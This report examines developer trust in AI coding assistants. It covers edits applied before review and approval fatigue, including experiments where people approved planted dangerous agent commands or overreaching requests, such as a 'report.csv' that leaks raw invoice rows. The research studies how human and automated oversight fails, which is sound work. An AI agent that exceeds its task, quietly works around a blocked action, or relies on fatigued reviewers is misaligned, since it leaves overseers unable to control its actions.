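Developers abandoned 31 percent of these completions within 15 minutes, and 21 percent of first edits removed the completion. Otherwise they tended to leave the code almost unchanged. Removal was more common after a developer had tried to adapt the code, for example by changing a value or a name. This suggests that many of them gave up when a small repair didn't work. The pattern was similar for all the models.

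Liang and colleagues used a language model to sort the later edits, and the results show that some of them do not correct AI mistakes.

| Type of edit | Share of saved versions | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Changing what the code does | 56% | A bug, a new requirement or ordinary further work |
| Improving its quality | 14% | A syntax error or a missing comment |
| Customising it | 10% | Correct code that didn't quite suit the developer |
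| Removing it | 9% | An error, a change of plan or an experiment that had served its purpose |

The reasons in the last column are partly guesswork that the edits alone can't confirm. The 31 percent may not apply to all completions, since the dataset includes only those the researchers could trace through later versions of a file. Still, a company that counted the abandoned completions as signs of trust would be wrong about many of them.

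Developers also rework larger edits. Liang and colleagues cite logs from about a thousand Google developers who asked an assistant for edits in ordinary language. After accepting an edit, the developers changed the code by hand 62 percent of the time and asked the assistant again 12 percent of the time. In a separate dataset of agent sessions, developers kept 44 percent of the code the agents wrote.

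### Planted errors in a programming class

*To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tests whether students notice wrong code suggestions by planting some. The researchers built Clover, a VS Code extension that suggests single lines of code using Google's Gemini 3 model. Clover is designed to occasionally suggest a line that conflicts with what the programmer is trying to do, such as `count--`, which subtracts one, when they need `count++`, which adds one. Students failed this "attention check" if they accepted the line without immediately changing it.

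The analysis covered 55 students in a first-year course at Temple University, who had an hour to solve a standard programming problem. Nobody told them about the planted errors beforehand. Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions by pressing Tab also failed a larger share of the checks. The correlation was 0.73, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly.

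This is weaker evidence than it looks that frequent acceptance goes with inattention, because part of the link comes from how the study measured them. Students usually failed a check by pressing Tab to accept a planted wrong line, which also counted towards their acceptance rate. Ten of the 55 students never accepted a suggestion with Tab, so they could fail a check only by typing out the wrong line themselves.

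Even without this overlap, a student who accepts more of everything will accept more bad lines. Suppose one student accepts 80 percent of the good suggestions and 40 percent of the planted errors, while another accepts 20 percent of the good suggestions and 10 percent of the errors. Both are twice as likely to accept a good line as a bad one, but the first accepts four times as many errors. The researchers would have to compare how each student treated good and bad suggestions to tell whether frequent acceptors are worse at spotting errors.

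The time students took to respond is a more independent sign of attention. They averaged 12.2 seconds, and those who took longer failed somewhat fewer checks, though with 55 students the correlation (−0.26) falls just short of statistical significance. Students who failed more checks didn't do clearly worse on the task (a correlation of −0.17), and students who ran their code more often failed more checks. Some may have accepted lines quickly and relied on running the program to reveal mistakes. That can be sensible if the tests are good, but it wouldn't catch the discount bug unless a test used an order of exactly 100 dollars.

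Hutchison and colleagues analysed only totals for the whole session, but Clover recorded the time of every suggestion and response, so researchers could use the same data to check whether students became more careful after accepting a planted error. A student would also have to discover the error before it could affect their trust.

### What developers say about their trust

Surveys measure trust directly, but the results depend heavily on the question. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 14,304 people said how much they trusted the output of AI tools or agents in their work.

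| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow's figure for trust in AI output can't be compared with its 2025 figure because the answer options changed. It adds up the four answers that begin with "trust" and reports that more than 87 percent of respondents had some trust, "a huge increase from 31% last year". In 2025, people could say that they trusted or distrusted the accuracy of AI tools, and ADTmag reports that 46 percent distrusted it, 33 percent trusted it and only 3 percent trusted it highly. (Published figures for trust in 2025 vary between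 29 and 33 percent.) Someone who somewhat distrusted AI in 2025 could easily say a year later that they trust it when they can verify the output, without having changed their mind.

Responses to a separate question about attitudes changed much less. According to Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026), 62 percent of respondents viewed AI tools favourably in 2026, compared with 59.7 percent in 2025 and 72 percent in 2024. Trust among people learning to program fell from 49.1 to 37.4 percent between 2024 and 2025, but the 2025 survey introduced a neutral option, which will account for part of the fall. It is therefore hard to say how far trust fell in 2025 or whether it recovered in 2026.

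The 2026 answers are more useful on their own. Nearly half of the respondents trust AI output only if they can easily check it. That policy works well for obvious errors but less well for errors that look right. A developer can think `total >= 100` was easy to check and still miss the problem. The survey also records what people say they do, and they may check less when they are busy. Respondents chose to take part, mostly after seeing the survey on Stack Overflow's own channels, so they aren't a random sample of developers, as Our World in Data points out.

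### Trust before and after an error

None of the evidence so far tracks the same person before and after an error. Psychologists have studied how people react when automated advice turns out to be wrong, mostly outside programming. A well-known finding is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it outperforms a person. According to *Human aversion?* (2025), Dietvorst and colleagues showed in 2015 that people penalise algorithms more than humans for the same mistakes. One explanation, which *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) takes from earlier research, is that people expect algorithms to be nearly perfect and so lose trust in them faster. Experts in a subject are often more averse than other people.

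If this applied to coding assistants, a single silly suggestion could put an experienced developer off using them for a long time. But people can also rely on automation too much, which psychologists call automation bias. Developers may also react less strongly to errors in code suggestions because they can edit nearly any suggestion, provided they notice that it needs editing. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) cites evidence that people are less averse to an algorithm when they can adjust its output, because they feel more in control.

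*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how far errors reduce people's willingness to use generative AI. In it, 577 American adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five were wrong, depending on the group. They then said how much they would pay to use the tool on a new diagram, knowing that they would earn 50 cents if it succeeded.

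| Errors seen, out of ten | Average bid | Break-even bid, if the tool goes on failing at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

People who saw more errors bid less, as the researchers had expected, but only slightly. The last column multiplies the 50-cent reward by the tool's success rate in the demonstration. By that standard, bids should have fallen by 20 cents from the first row to the last, but they fell by 6. In Lee and See's terms, the participants' trust had low resolution. They undervalued a tool that was nearly always right and bid close to the correct price for one that failed half the time, which is different from reacting harshly to each error. However, participants had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams, so even those who had seen only one error may have expected less success than in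 the demonstration.

Anthis and colleagues also expected mistakes on easy diagrams to do more damage than mistakes on hard ones. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is the closest available test of whether silly mistakes are especially harmful, and it gives little support to the idea. But a mistake on an easy diagram is not necessarily an obvious one, and the participants had no code to maintain afterwards.

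People also reject correct advice. In an aircraft-identification experiment, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that the general public rejected 45.1 percent of the correct AI advice, and people at the US military academy at West Point rejected 44.4 percent. The researchers classed all these rejections as algorithm aversion, although some people may have been confident in their own answer. They suggest that future studies measure trust before and after people use the system.

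Shah and colleagues asked 71 computer science students at the University of California, San Diego about their trust in Copilot before a lecture on it, after the lecture, and after a ten-day project in which the students used it to add a feature to a large program. They did not time the questions around particular errors.

| When | Trust rose | No change | Trust fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the lecture | 49.3% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
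| After the project | 39.4% | 23.9% | 36.6% |

Many more students lost trust in Copilot after working with it for ten days than after the lecture. Of the 26 whose trust fell during the project, 54 percent mentioned incorrect code. The same share said that Copilot needed a competent programmer to do the parts of the work it couldn't. Some said it failed to find the right file however much information they gave it.

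Students did not always lose trust in Copilot after seeing its errors. The lecturer had deliberately pointed out cases where Copilot was wrong, and 26 percent of the students whose trust rose after the lecture mentioned incorrect code in their explanation. Students' average agreement that they could predict Copilot's behavior also rose, from 2.59 to 3.58 on a five-point scale. After the project, some students whose trust hadn't changed said Copilot had performed as they expected. An error may reduce trust less if the developer knew the tool was likely to make it, but the lecture had several other parts, so these results can't prove this.

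Shah and colleagues report that average agreement with the statement "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" rose only slightly over the whole study, from 2.96 to 3.15, and neither step of that rise was statistically significant. The study had no group without Copilot, and the students used the version available in spring 2025. About half had never used it before, so they were forming a first impression. A professional who has used an assistant for years may react less to one more mistake.

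No published experiment appears to have tracked professional programmers' trust before and after a current coding tool made an error. *Mapping the Trust Terrain* (2025), a review of trust in language models for software engineering, called for long-term studies of how trust builds or erodes with experience. A direct test would give professionals the three kinds of error in random order and make sure they discovered the errors that look right. It would then record how much they said they trusted the tool and how long they spent on each of the next few suggestions.

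## Edits applied before review

A developer can read a wrong suggestion and dismiss it with Escape in a few seconds. If the tool has already written the suggestion into the file, the developer has to notice the change, work out what was there before and restore it. This is the main reason to expect automatic edits to reduce trust more than suggestions that wait for approval. Its strength depends on what the tool has changed by the time the developer looks, which differs even between editors with nearly identical buttons.

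### What changes in the file, and when

The text in the editor, the saved file on disk and the record in version control can all differ. Tests normally run on the saved file. Git compares that file with the last commit, and developers stage the changes they want to include in the next commit. The table shows the usual state after a tool has made a change but before the developer responds.

| | Preview first | Apply first | Auto-accept |
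|---|---|---|---|
| In the editor | Old code, with the proposal in or beside it | New code, usually highlighted, with Keep and Undo buttons | New code, often with no highlighting |
| On disk | Old code | New code | New code |
| What the tests run | Old code | New code | New code |
| In Git | No change | An uncommitted change | An uncommitted change |
| If the developer commits everything now | The old code stays | The new code goes in | The new code goes in |
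| To get the old code back | Nothing to do | Press Undo | Use Git or a checkpoint, or retype it |

Applying edits before review is much closer to auto-accept than the accept and reject buttons suggest. The editor labels the edits "pending", but the label doesn't affect the tests or what Git commits. This confused ivan_terrible, a user of Antigravity, Google's editor for coding agents. In *Purpose of accept/reject in editor view*, ivan_terrible asked how accepting a change differs from ignoring it if the agent has already written it and the next commit will include it anyway. An earlier reply had explained that accepting puts the change into the file, which doesn't answer the question if the change is already there.

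Microsoft's guides to VS Code disagree about whether an agent's edits are saved before review. *Reviewing and controlling agent changes* says the edits "are not saved until you explicitly accept them", while the guide to reviewing and reverting changes says they are already on disk.

The second account is almost certainly right for current Copilot sessions in the editor window. It is more specific, and it covers changes that Microsoft plans for February 2027, so someone has updated it recently. It also explains why developers can stage a pending edit, since Git can only stage changes that are in the saved file. The other guide may use "saved" loosely to mean "kept", or its description may be out of date. When GitHub renamed the buttons "Keep" and "Undo" in early 2025, it wrote that Copilot "applies and saves these changes as users keep or undo them", which is consistent with either account.

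Pressing Keep clears only the pending label and doesn't stage or commit anything. But staging a file also keeps its pending edits, so a developer who stages everything before reviewing it loses the highlighting and the Undo buttons.

The review list is also incomplete because it includes only edits that the agent makes with supported editing tools. If the agent runs a terminal command that replaces a word in 40 files, none of those changes appears in the list, and undoing all pending edits leaves them in place. VS Code advises developers to look for them in the Source Control view. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* describes a similar limit on what the company's agent, Claude, can rewind, since its checkpoints track only changes from three named editing tools.

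Some VS Code sessions have no Keep step. Developers who use Claude or OpenAI's Codex in the editor, or any agent in the separate Agents window, compare diffs of files that the agent has already saved. This is effectively auto-accept, even though nobody has turned that setting on. The setting itself, with its countdown, works only in an older type of session that Microsoft will remove in February 2027. The Agents window lets developers mark a file as reviewed and clears the mark if the file changes again, but the agent's edits are saved whether or not anyone has reviewed them.

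### Visual Studio, Cursor and Xcode

Visual Studio shows Copilot's proposed changes as diffs in each affected file, and the developer presses Tab to accept a change or Alt+Delete to reject it. Since version 18.6 of the 2026 edition, one tab can show the diffs from every file. Microsoft's *What is GitHub Copilot Edits?* doesn't specify when the new code is saved to disk, so a developer who wants to test only accepted code should check the saved file first.

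A reply to Akrm_Al-Hakimi in the Cursor forum thread *Cursor keeps forcing auto-accept when in agent mode* explains that Cursor's agent writes to the files directly and then shows diffs with buttons to accept or reject them. The user had set Cursor's Auto-Run option to ask every time, but the option covers only terminal commands and calls to outside tools. A reply in another thread, *Bring back per-change Apply + inline diff review*, says instead that turning Auto-Run off should make the agent ask before it applies changes. Until Cursor clears this up, developers who need a preview can't rely on that option.

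Cursor also has an auto-accept mode, which a popup calls Auto Keep. If the developer turns off the Inline Diffs setting, changes go into the files without being displayed for review, according to *How to disable auto-keep*. *Cursor 3.5.17 removed Keep/Undo and applies Agent changes directly*, posted in May 2026, describes a user who lost the review buttons after an update and couldn't find the setting to restore them. It was in Cursor's own settings rather than those inherited from VS Code.

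Xcode, Apple's editor, gives developers different controls over edits by chat models and by agents. Chat has an "Automatically apply code changes" button. When it is off, Xcode marks each change as a proposal, and the developer clicks to apply it. For agents, Apple's *Writing code with intelligence in Xcode* describes a plan mode, in which the developer approves a design before the agent modifies any code. Approving a plan gives the developer less control than approving edits, because the agent can still make mistakes in the code when it follows a good plan.

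The controls for going back also differ, mainly in what they do to the developer's own work.

| Control | What it restores | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Undo in VS Code | One edit, one file or all pending edits | Changes from terminal commands stay |
| Restore Checkpoint in VS Code | Affected files as they were before a chosen request | The later conversation disappears; effects of commands and outside services stay |
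| Reset changes in Visual Studio | The listed files as they were before Copilot's edits | The developer's own edits to those files disappear too |
| Restore Checkpoint in Cursor | The agent's changes | It doesn't track the developer's own edits |
| History in Xcode | The project as it was after an earlier prompt | It needs a Git repository |
| Discarding changes in Git | Files as they were when last staged or committed | The developer's own unstaged edits disappear too |

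The Cursor entry is based on Cursor's 2025 documentation and may be out of date. Visual Studio's checkpoints last only until the developer closes the program. Xcode also has an Undo Changes button for the latest response. At Apple's 2026 developer conference, someone asked Apple for an "Undo Agent Changes" button, complaining that Git was the only way to undo the changes when an agent edited many files.

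### Ten edits, one of them wrong

Take the shop from the earlier example, with its discount on orders over 100 dollars. The number 100 appears in many places in its code, and the developer asks an agent to turn it into a setting called `minimumOrder`. The agent makes ten edits. One creates the setting, with the value 100. Eight correctly change `total > 100` to `total > minimumOrder`. The last one changes

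`price * percentOff / 100`

to

`price * percentOff / minimumOrder`

This is wrong, because that 100 converted a percentage. Every test still passes because the setting is also 100. The bug appears months later, when somebody raises the minimum order to 200 dollars and the shop starts giving customers half the discount it promised.

When the tool previews edits first, the developer sees ten proposals, and the old code stays in place until they respond. They can accept nine and reject the last, but they can't test the result until they accept something. If they accept a line that uses `minimumOrder` before the edit that creates it, the program won't run.

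If the tool applies edits before review, the developer can run the tests immediately. Here the tests pass even though one of the ten edits is faulty. If the developer then reviews the highlighted edits, they can keep nine and undo the faulty one. Microsoft uses the same nine-to-one split to explain why VS Code has separate buttons for each edit. If the developer stages all the files because the tests passed, VS Code keeps all ten edits, including the faulty one.

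If auto-accept applies ten edits and one is wrong, all ten appear in the Git diff, along with anything else the developer has changed since the last commit. Restoring a checkpoint would remove the nine good edits as well as the bad one, so it's easier to correct the bad line by hand.

In all three cases, the developer can reverse the error in seconds once they have found it. Finding it is harder, and previewing edits first gives only limited help because the wrong diff looks very much like the eight correct ones above it. Previewing does guarantee that an edit the developer never looks at does no harm, unless they press "accept all".

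Accepting a whole batch of edits with one button is riskier than accepting a single suggestion. If each edit independently has a 99 percent chance of being right, ten edits have about a 90 percent chance of all being right. At 90 percent per edit, that chance falls to about 35 percent. In *Bring back per-change Apply + inline diff review*, a Cursor user reports that agents often get 90 percent of the code right but make one or two changes that the user has to reject.

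### How automatic edits could erode trust

The argument against applying edits before review is that developers can't judge a change once the old code disappears from view, don't know how far the change extends, and have to find and reverse any errors themselves. When something breaks, it also isn't clear whether the developer or the tool is responsible. Each of these problems could make developers trust the tool less, but the evidence for them varies a lot.

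Whether the old code disappears depends mostly on how the editor displays the change. The IntelliCode participants who felt that gray text mangled their code were looking at an unchanged file. An editor that applies a change and then shows it as a diff keeps the old code in view. Applying edits before review therefore hides the old code only in modes with no diff, such as Cursor with Inline Diffs off.

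A bug in Cursor provides better evidence that developers mind not knowing the extent of a change. In early 2026, when Cursor's agent changed several files or functions, the editor showed only the first diff and applied the rest silently, as a reply in *Cursor's Agent automatic apply changes to my files* confirms. The "undo all" button didn't reverse the hidden edits, according to *Not all Agent edits are shown in diff view*. One user in *Cursor Keeps Auto-Accepting Its Own Changes* began comparing files in Git after every agent run to avoid missing anything, and another called the editor unusable.

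We would expect this kind of extra checking if developers trusted the tool less, and it was also sensible because the review display was incomplete. The evidence is a few posts by people annoyed enough to write them, reacting to a fault in the software. Developers might not react this way to a tool that reliably showed every edit it had applied.

The user who started *Bring back per-change Apply + inline diff review* writes, "I lose trust in every Agent run," because changes seem to land in the files before the user has approved them. The same user also objects to settings that are hard to find and to a single review button covering 1,181 added and 413 removed lines, so a preview of all 1,594 changed lines in one block would probably have been annoying too. The reply mentions a related thread with 386 likes, so many other people dislike the current review process, though the likes don't show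 which part of it they object to.

Applying an edit can also introduce errors that a suggestion in a chat panel wouldn't, because the tool has to fit the new code into a file that may have changed in the meantime. In Microsoft's *Smarter AI Edits in Visual Studio Copilot* (2025), the Visual Studio team recalls that its early methods, which matched text by fixed rules, succeeded only about half the time, and that the resulting error markings made even good suggestions hard to trust. The team now has an AI model write out how the whole file should look, compares that with the actual file, and shows the edits line by line as they arrive so that developers can follow them. Microsoft reports no measurements of trust, but the explanation is plausible, since a developer who sees broken code can't easily tell whether the suggestion was bad or was inserted in the wrong place.

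In *Integrated AI just destroys code?!*, an Xcode user describes asking the assistant a question, getting a made-up answer, and then finding that Xcode had changed several files to match it. The user had no uncommitted work, so they could reverse everything with Git. Undoing the edits would have been much harder if those files had also contained a morning's uncommitted work. An Apple engineer replied that the automatic-apply option might have been on.

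This user also asked, "So what did I do wrong?", which is a question about responsibility. Under preview first, the developer agrees to a change before it is applied, but under auto-accept there may be no moment of agreement and no record of one. The Cursor user who checks every run in Git complained that nobody can tell afterwards which edits a person approved and which the editor accepted automatically.

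There is little evidence on whether unclear responsibility lowers trust. Developers who approved a bad edit might blame themselves and keep trusting the tool, whereas they would blame the tool for an edit they never had a say in. If so, automatic edits would damage trust more, but partly because approving edits makes developers too forgiving of the tool.

### Automatic repair at Bloomberg

Even before language models were good at changing code, companies had to decide how far to let software change it. Bloomberg, the financial data company, built a tool called Fixie that learns small fixes from earlier code changes and proposes them as pull requests, which need a colleague's approval before they join the shared code. For *Towards Developer-Centered Automatic Program Repair*, Winter, Nowack and colleagues (2022) held six focus groups with 17 people who built, used or advised on Fixie.

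When asked whether Fixie should ever merge its fixes automatically, many users disliked the idea. One wouldn't accept it "in any case". Others would accept it if the changes were very minor, the tests were thorough, they got advance notice, or developers had approved 99 percent of fixes without hesitation for six to eight months. Two security specialists feared that a wrong fix could make the code less secure. The users' conditions are close to those the earlier cost calculation supports, since they require fixes to be very likely right and to do little harm if wrong.

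Fixie's own developers believed that putting users "in the driving seat" would increase their confidence in the fixes. Users did want control over what entered the code, but they didn't want to always have to start the tool themselves, and were happy for it to run unprompted as long as somebody reviewed the result. When the researchers showed them a dashboard for applying a fix across many projects, one asked why Fixie couldn't find the places to apply it and open the pull requests itself. Another wanted a "try" button beside "apply", to inspect the results and start again as often as necessary.

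The focus groups also raised a problem of responsibility. One engineer, who would normally ask a colleague about a puzzling pull request, ignored one from Fixie because there was nobody to ask. This happened even though a person still had to approve each change. If Fixie had merged the fix itself, the engineer would have faced the same puzzle in code that was already part of the product.

Nobody in these groups had worked with automatic merging, so they were predicting how they would feel about it. Trust also came up less often than practical matters, such as the timing and size of the pull requests, which matter a great deal. Engineers accepted 61 of 127 changes (48 percent) at an organised event where teams competed to update old code, compared with roughly 10 percent in general.

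A follow-up at Bloomberg shows that engineers may want to reject even a fix they agree with. *User-Centric Deployment of Automated Program Repair at Bloomberg* (Williams, Mechtaev and colleagues, 2023) describes B-Assist, a tool that adds suggested fixes to engineers' open pull requests. Eleven people looked at ten example fixes and chose how they would respond to each. All 11 rated a fix that removed dead code (code that no longer does anything) as useful, but eight would have made the change in their own way. If the tool had applied it automatically, most of them would presumably have rewritten it.

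In an earlier survey of 34 engineers for the same project, 40 percent chose the ability to accept or reject fixes as the feature that would most encourage them to use the tool. The only other named feature was integration with GitHub, which 51 percent chose. Such a result is often a reason to favour review, but it doesn't show how many engineers would object to automatic fixes.

### Forecasts that people can adjust

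No published study appears to have randomly assigned developers to either automatic edits or edits they reviewed first and measured their trust over time. The Codellaborator experiment came closest, but it measured disruption over three short tasks and didn't separate unrequested edits from unrequested messages.

Experiments outside programming provide good evidence that people are more willing to use an algorithm when they have a little control. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) paid people to predict how well real school students had done on a mathematics test. Participants could use their own forecasts or a statistical model's, and they knew the model was off by 17.5 percentile points on average.

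| What people could do with the model's forecasts | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| Lab study: change nothing | 32% |
| Lab study: overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
| Lab study: adjust each by up to 10 points | 76% |
| Online study: change nothing | 47% |
| Online study: adjust each by up to 10 points | 71% |
| Online study: adjust each by up to 5 points | 71% |
| Online study: adjust each by up to 2 points | 68% |

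The lab study had 288 participants and the online study 816. Being able to move a forecast by two points on a 100-point scale had nearly the same effect as being able to move it by ten. People wanted some control, but how much they had made no detectable difference. The option to adjust also mattered for advice from humans. In a further experiment, it raised the share of people who chose another person's forecasts from 21 to 41 percent.

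In a third study, with 818 people, those who could adjust the model's forecasts in the first round were more satisfied with the process. In the second round, 30 percent of them chose to use the model with no adjustments, compared with 12 percent of those who'd had no control in the first round. This suggests that early control can make people more comfortable with automation later. But the people without control had never made their own forecasts, so they hadn't found out how inaccurate their forecasts were, and that may explain some of the gap.

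These experiments support keeping an undo button, and perhaps suggest that a simple one would be enough. They don't quite show that tools should preview edits before applying them, because a developer whose tool applies edits first can still change every line afterwards. The participants who could change nothing are more like developers who can't undo an automatic edit, and none of the four editors imposes that restriction. However, everyone who adjusted a forecast could see it first, whereas auto-accept without a diff lets developers change an edit but doesn't show them where it is.

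People who are willing to use a tool may still use it badly. In the third study, people who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged were more accurate in the first round than those who could change them freely. Developers who can reject edits will sometimes reject good ones. A later replication, *Overcoming algorithm aversion: A comparison between process and outcome control*, only partly confirmed the benefit of letting people adjust the output.

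### When applying first works well

Many developers already let software rewrite their code without asking. A formatter changes spacing and line breaks to fit a chosen style, often whenever the developer saves the file. At Bloomberg, engineers wanted formatting suggestions from B-Assist only for problems that their automatic tools hadn't already fixed, and only in bulk. One said that applying them one at a time "sounds rather painful". All 11 people in the later interviews would have accepted both formatting fixes they saw, though several added that the fixes would have to match their editor's settings.

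Formatters are an exception to the general argument because they follow fixed rules the team has chosen, give the same result every time, and almost never change what the program does. This leaves a developer with hardly anything to check. An edit from a language model usually has none of these properties, even when developers are just as likely to welcome it. The success of formatters shows that developers don't object to automatic changes as such, but it is poor evidence that they would accept automatic changes to a discount calculation.

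A more general advantage of applying edits first is that developers can run a change before judging it, as some of the students in Kerr and colleagues' study did. Agents depend on this too. Apple says an agent in Xcode may build the app to check its own changes and fix any errors before the developer sees the result. It couldn't do that if every edit had to wait for approval.

Some developers review their code elsewhere and find the editor's buttons a nuisance. leoing (2025) asked Cursor for an "always keep all" switch, having done all reviewing in Git and sometimes forgotten to press the button. Cursor has a setting that accepts an agent's edits when the developer commits them. *Auto-Accept on Commit does not Work* (February 2026) reports that it had stopped working for a user who also preferred to judge changes in Git and discard the unwanted ones there. For people who work like this, auto-accept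 removes a duplicate step and the review still happens. Their files look the same as those of a developer who never reviews anything, so a company can't tell from the setting alone how carefully its code gets checked.

Developers can get much of both benefits by giving the agent its own copy of the project. VS Code supports this with worktrees (extra working copies of a Git repository) and with cloud sessions that end in a pull request. The agent applies its edits and runs tests in the copy, leaving the developer's working files unchanged. The developer can then try out the finished change on a separate branch before deciding whether to merge it. This doesn't make the wrong `minimumOrder` line any easier to spot, but if the developer overlooks the whole batch, the old discount code stays in place.

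## Why approval prompts stop working

An agent could also show an approval prompt before every edit and every command. The prompts should help most with commands, because the Undo button can't reverse them.

Approval prompts stop working when developers stop reading them closely. Even the small `minimumOrder` job might involve several searches, ten edits, a formatter and three test runs, each with its own request. A developer who has approved the same test command eleven times has little reason to read the twelfth request closely, and could approve one that deletes a folder. This loss of attention from having to approve too much is called approval fatigue.

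Most of the data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Until August 2026, it asked by default before running commands or modifying files.

### The 97 percent approval rate

Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 percent. The company thinks a rate this high means many people click through by reflex.

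A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that developers have stopped reading prompts carefully. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a developer who reads every prompt and judges each one correctly will still approve 99.9 percent of them.

It also leaves out prompts that people have switched off. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules cover any Python or Node program, which in practice allows almost anything. Sixty-two percent of users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands at some point. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

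Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3 percent of single actions. Some of this gap could come from plans containing more actions. If a developer objects to 3 percent of actions, a plan with 16 independent actions has a 39 percent chance of including at least one they object to. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that each user message sets off around ten actions on average, and a plan of that size would have a 26 percent chance. Developers may well read plans more closely than prompts, but the rejection rates don't measure the difference.

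### A planted dangerous command

An experiment in Anthropic's August post gives better evidence that people miss dangerous commands in permission prompts. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. Anthropic also tested its automated check, an AI model that decides whether an action can go ahead, on the same commands.

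The testers blocked 13.6 percent of the commands and the check blocked 89 percent.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding a tester's review to the check would have stopped only six more commands, raising the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The testers blocked 14.6 percent of the commands that the check caught but only 5.2 percent of those it missed, so the missed commands seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

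The share of dangerous commands that the testers blocked also fell, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would cause such a drop, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers from the start.

Fatigue during the session can't be the main problem, however, because testers missed about 83 percent of the commands even when they were fresh. They may already have been in the habit of clicking "approve", or failed to recognise what the commands would do. Some may not have cared much what happened to a test environment. Their catch rate of 13.6 percent is below the roughly 18 percent needed to make asking worth the reading time in the invented example earlier.

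The result comes from a vendor working for a company that was about to change its default, and the testers weren't working in their own codebases. A developer might be more careful with a real production database, or less careful in a project where the requests have become routine. The check's false alarms matter too, because the comparison covers only dangerous commands, and blocking everything would have scored 100 percent.

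The most important limit for code suggestions is that the prompts concerned commands, not code edits. A clearly dangerous command should alarm anyone who reads it, whereas the wrong `minimumOrder` line looks much like the correct ones around it. But a diff gives the developer more information than a command does. The 13.6 percent is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of wrong edits that developers would catch.

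### When people do catch bad requests

People have done much better in other experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 American adults from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and errands. One group had to approve each of the assistant's 18 actions, which were described in plain words. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a lounge pass at the airport.

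In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each reviewed 12 agent requests, half of which broke an instruction the user had given at the start. In the paper's main example, the user tells the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called `report.csv`. The request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that the agent filled the file with raw invoice rows.

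| Experiment | What the prompt displayed | Bad requests | Share of bad requests that people blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | A dangerous command in an ordinary permission prompt | One planted per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, approval of every action | A plain description of the action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, basic prompt | A short description of the action | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
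| Hossain and colleagues, fullest prompt | The user's original instruction, the file's history and the combined effect | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, since the people and the tasks differed. The frequency of bad requests probably matters a lot. People soon learn to check requests when half of them are bad, but a developer who has seen only harmless commands all week learns not to. "Bad" also means different things across the rows. Many of Yan's participants may have welcomed an action they hadn't asked for, and 30 of the 34 people in this group let the assistant call the airport to confirm their flight.

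Better information clearly helped in the study by Hossain and colleagues. People approved 55.0 percent of the unsafe requests with the basic prompt, 43.3 percent when it included the exact details of the action, and 32.5 percent when it also included the original instruction and a log of earlier steps. Organising the same facts into a statement of the combined effect lowered the rate to 24.2 percent, although this last drop could be due to chance.

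The extra information raised the median decision time from 16.3 seconds with the basic prompt to 33.2 seconds with the fullest one. At those speeds, a developer would spend 27 minutes on 100 basic prompts and 55 minutes on 100 full ones. People also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests, 85.8 percent compared with 91.7 percent. Prompts like these could be practical for a few important actions but hardly for every test run.

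Asking less often isn't enough by itself, though. Another group in Yan's experiment first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. This cut the number of prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9. But the group approved 66.8 percent of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3 percent in the group that was asked about every action.

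People who had chosen "never" for a category weren't asked about it, which explains part of this difference but not all of it. For the lounge pass, 31 of the 35 people with rules saw a prompt and 19 approved it. Even if the other four had all refused, the approval rate would have been 54 percent, well above the 32 percent in the group without rules. Setting the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risks, but Yan can't tell from the data. Some people also joined the rules group after random assignment had ended.

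### Replacing the prompt with a check

Anthropic responded by no longer asking users to approve most actions. On 14 August 2026, it began to make auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and in October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. In this mode, the automated check reviews risky kinds of action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Claude then looks for another way to do the task. If the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the prompts return. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

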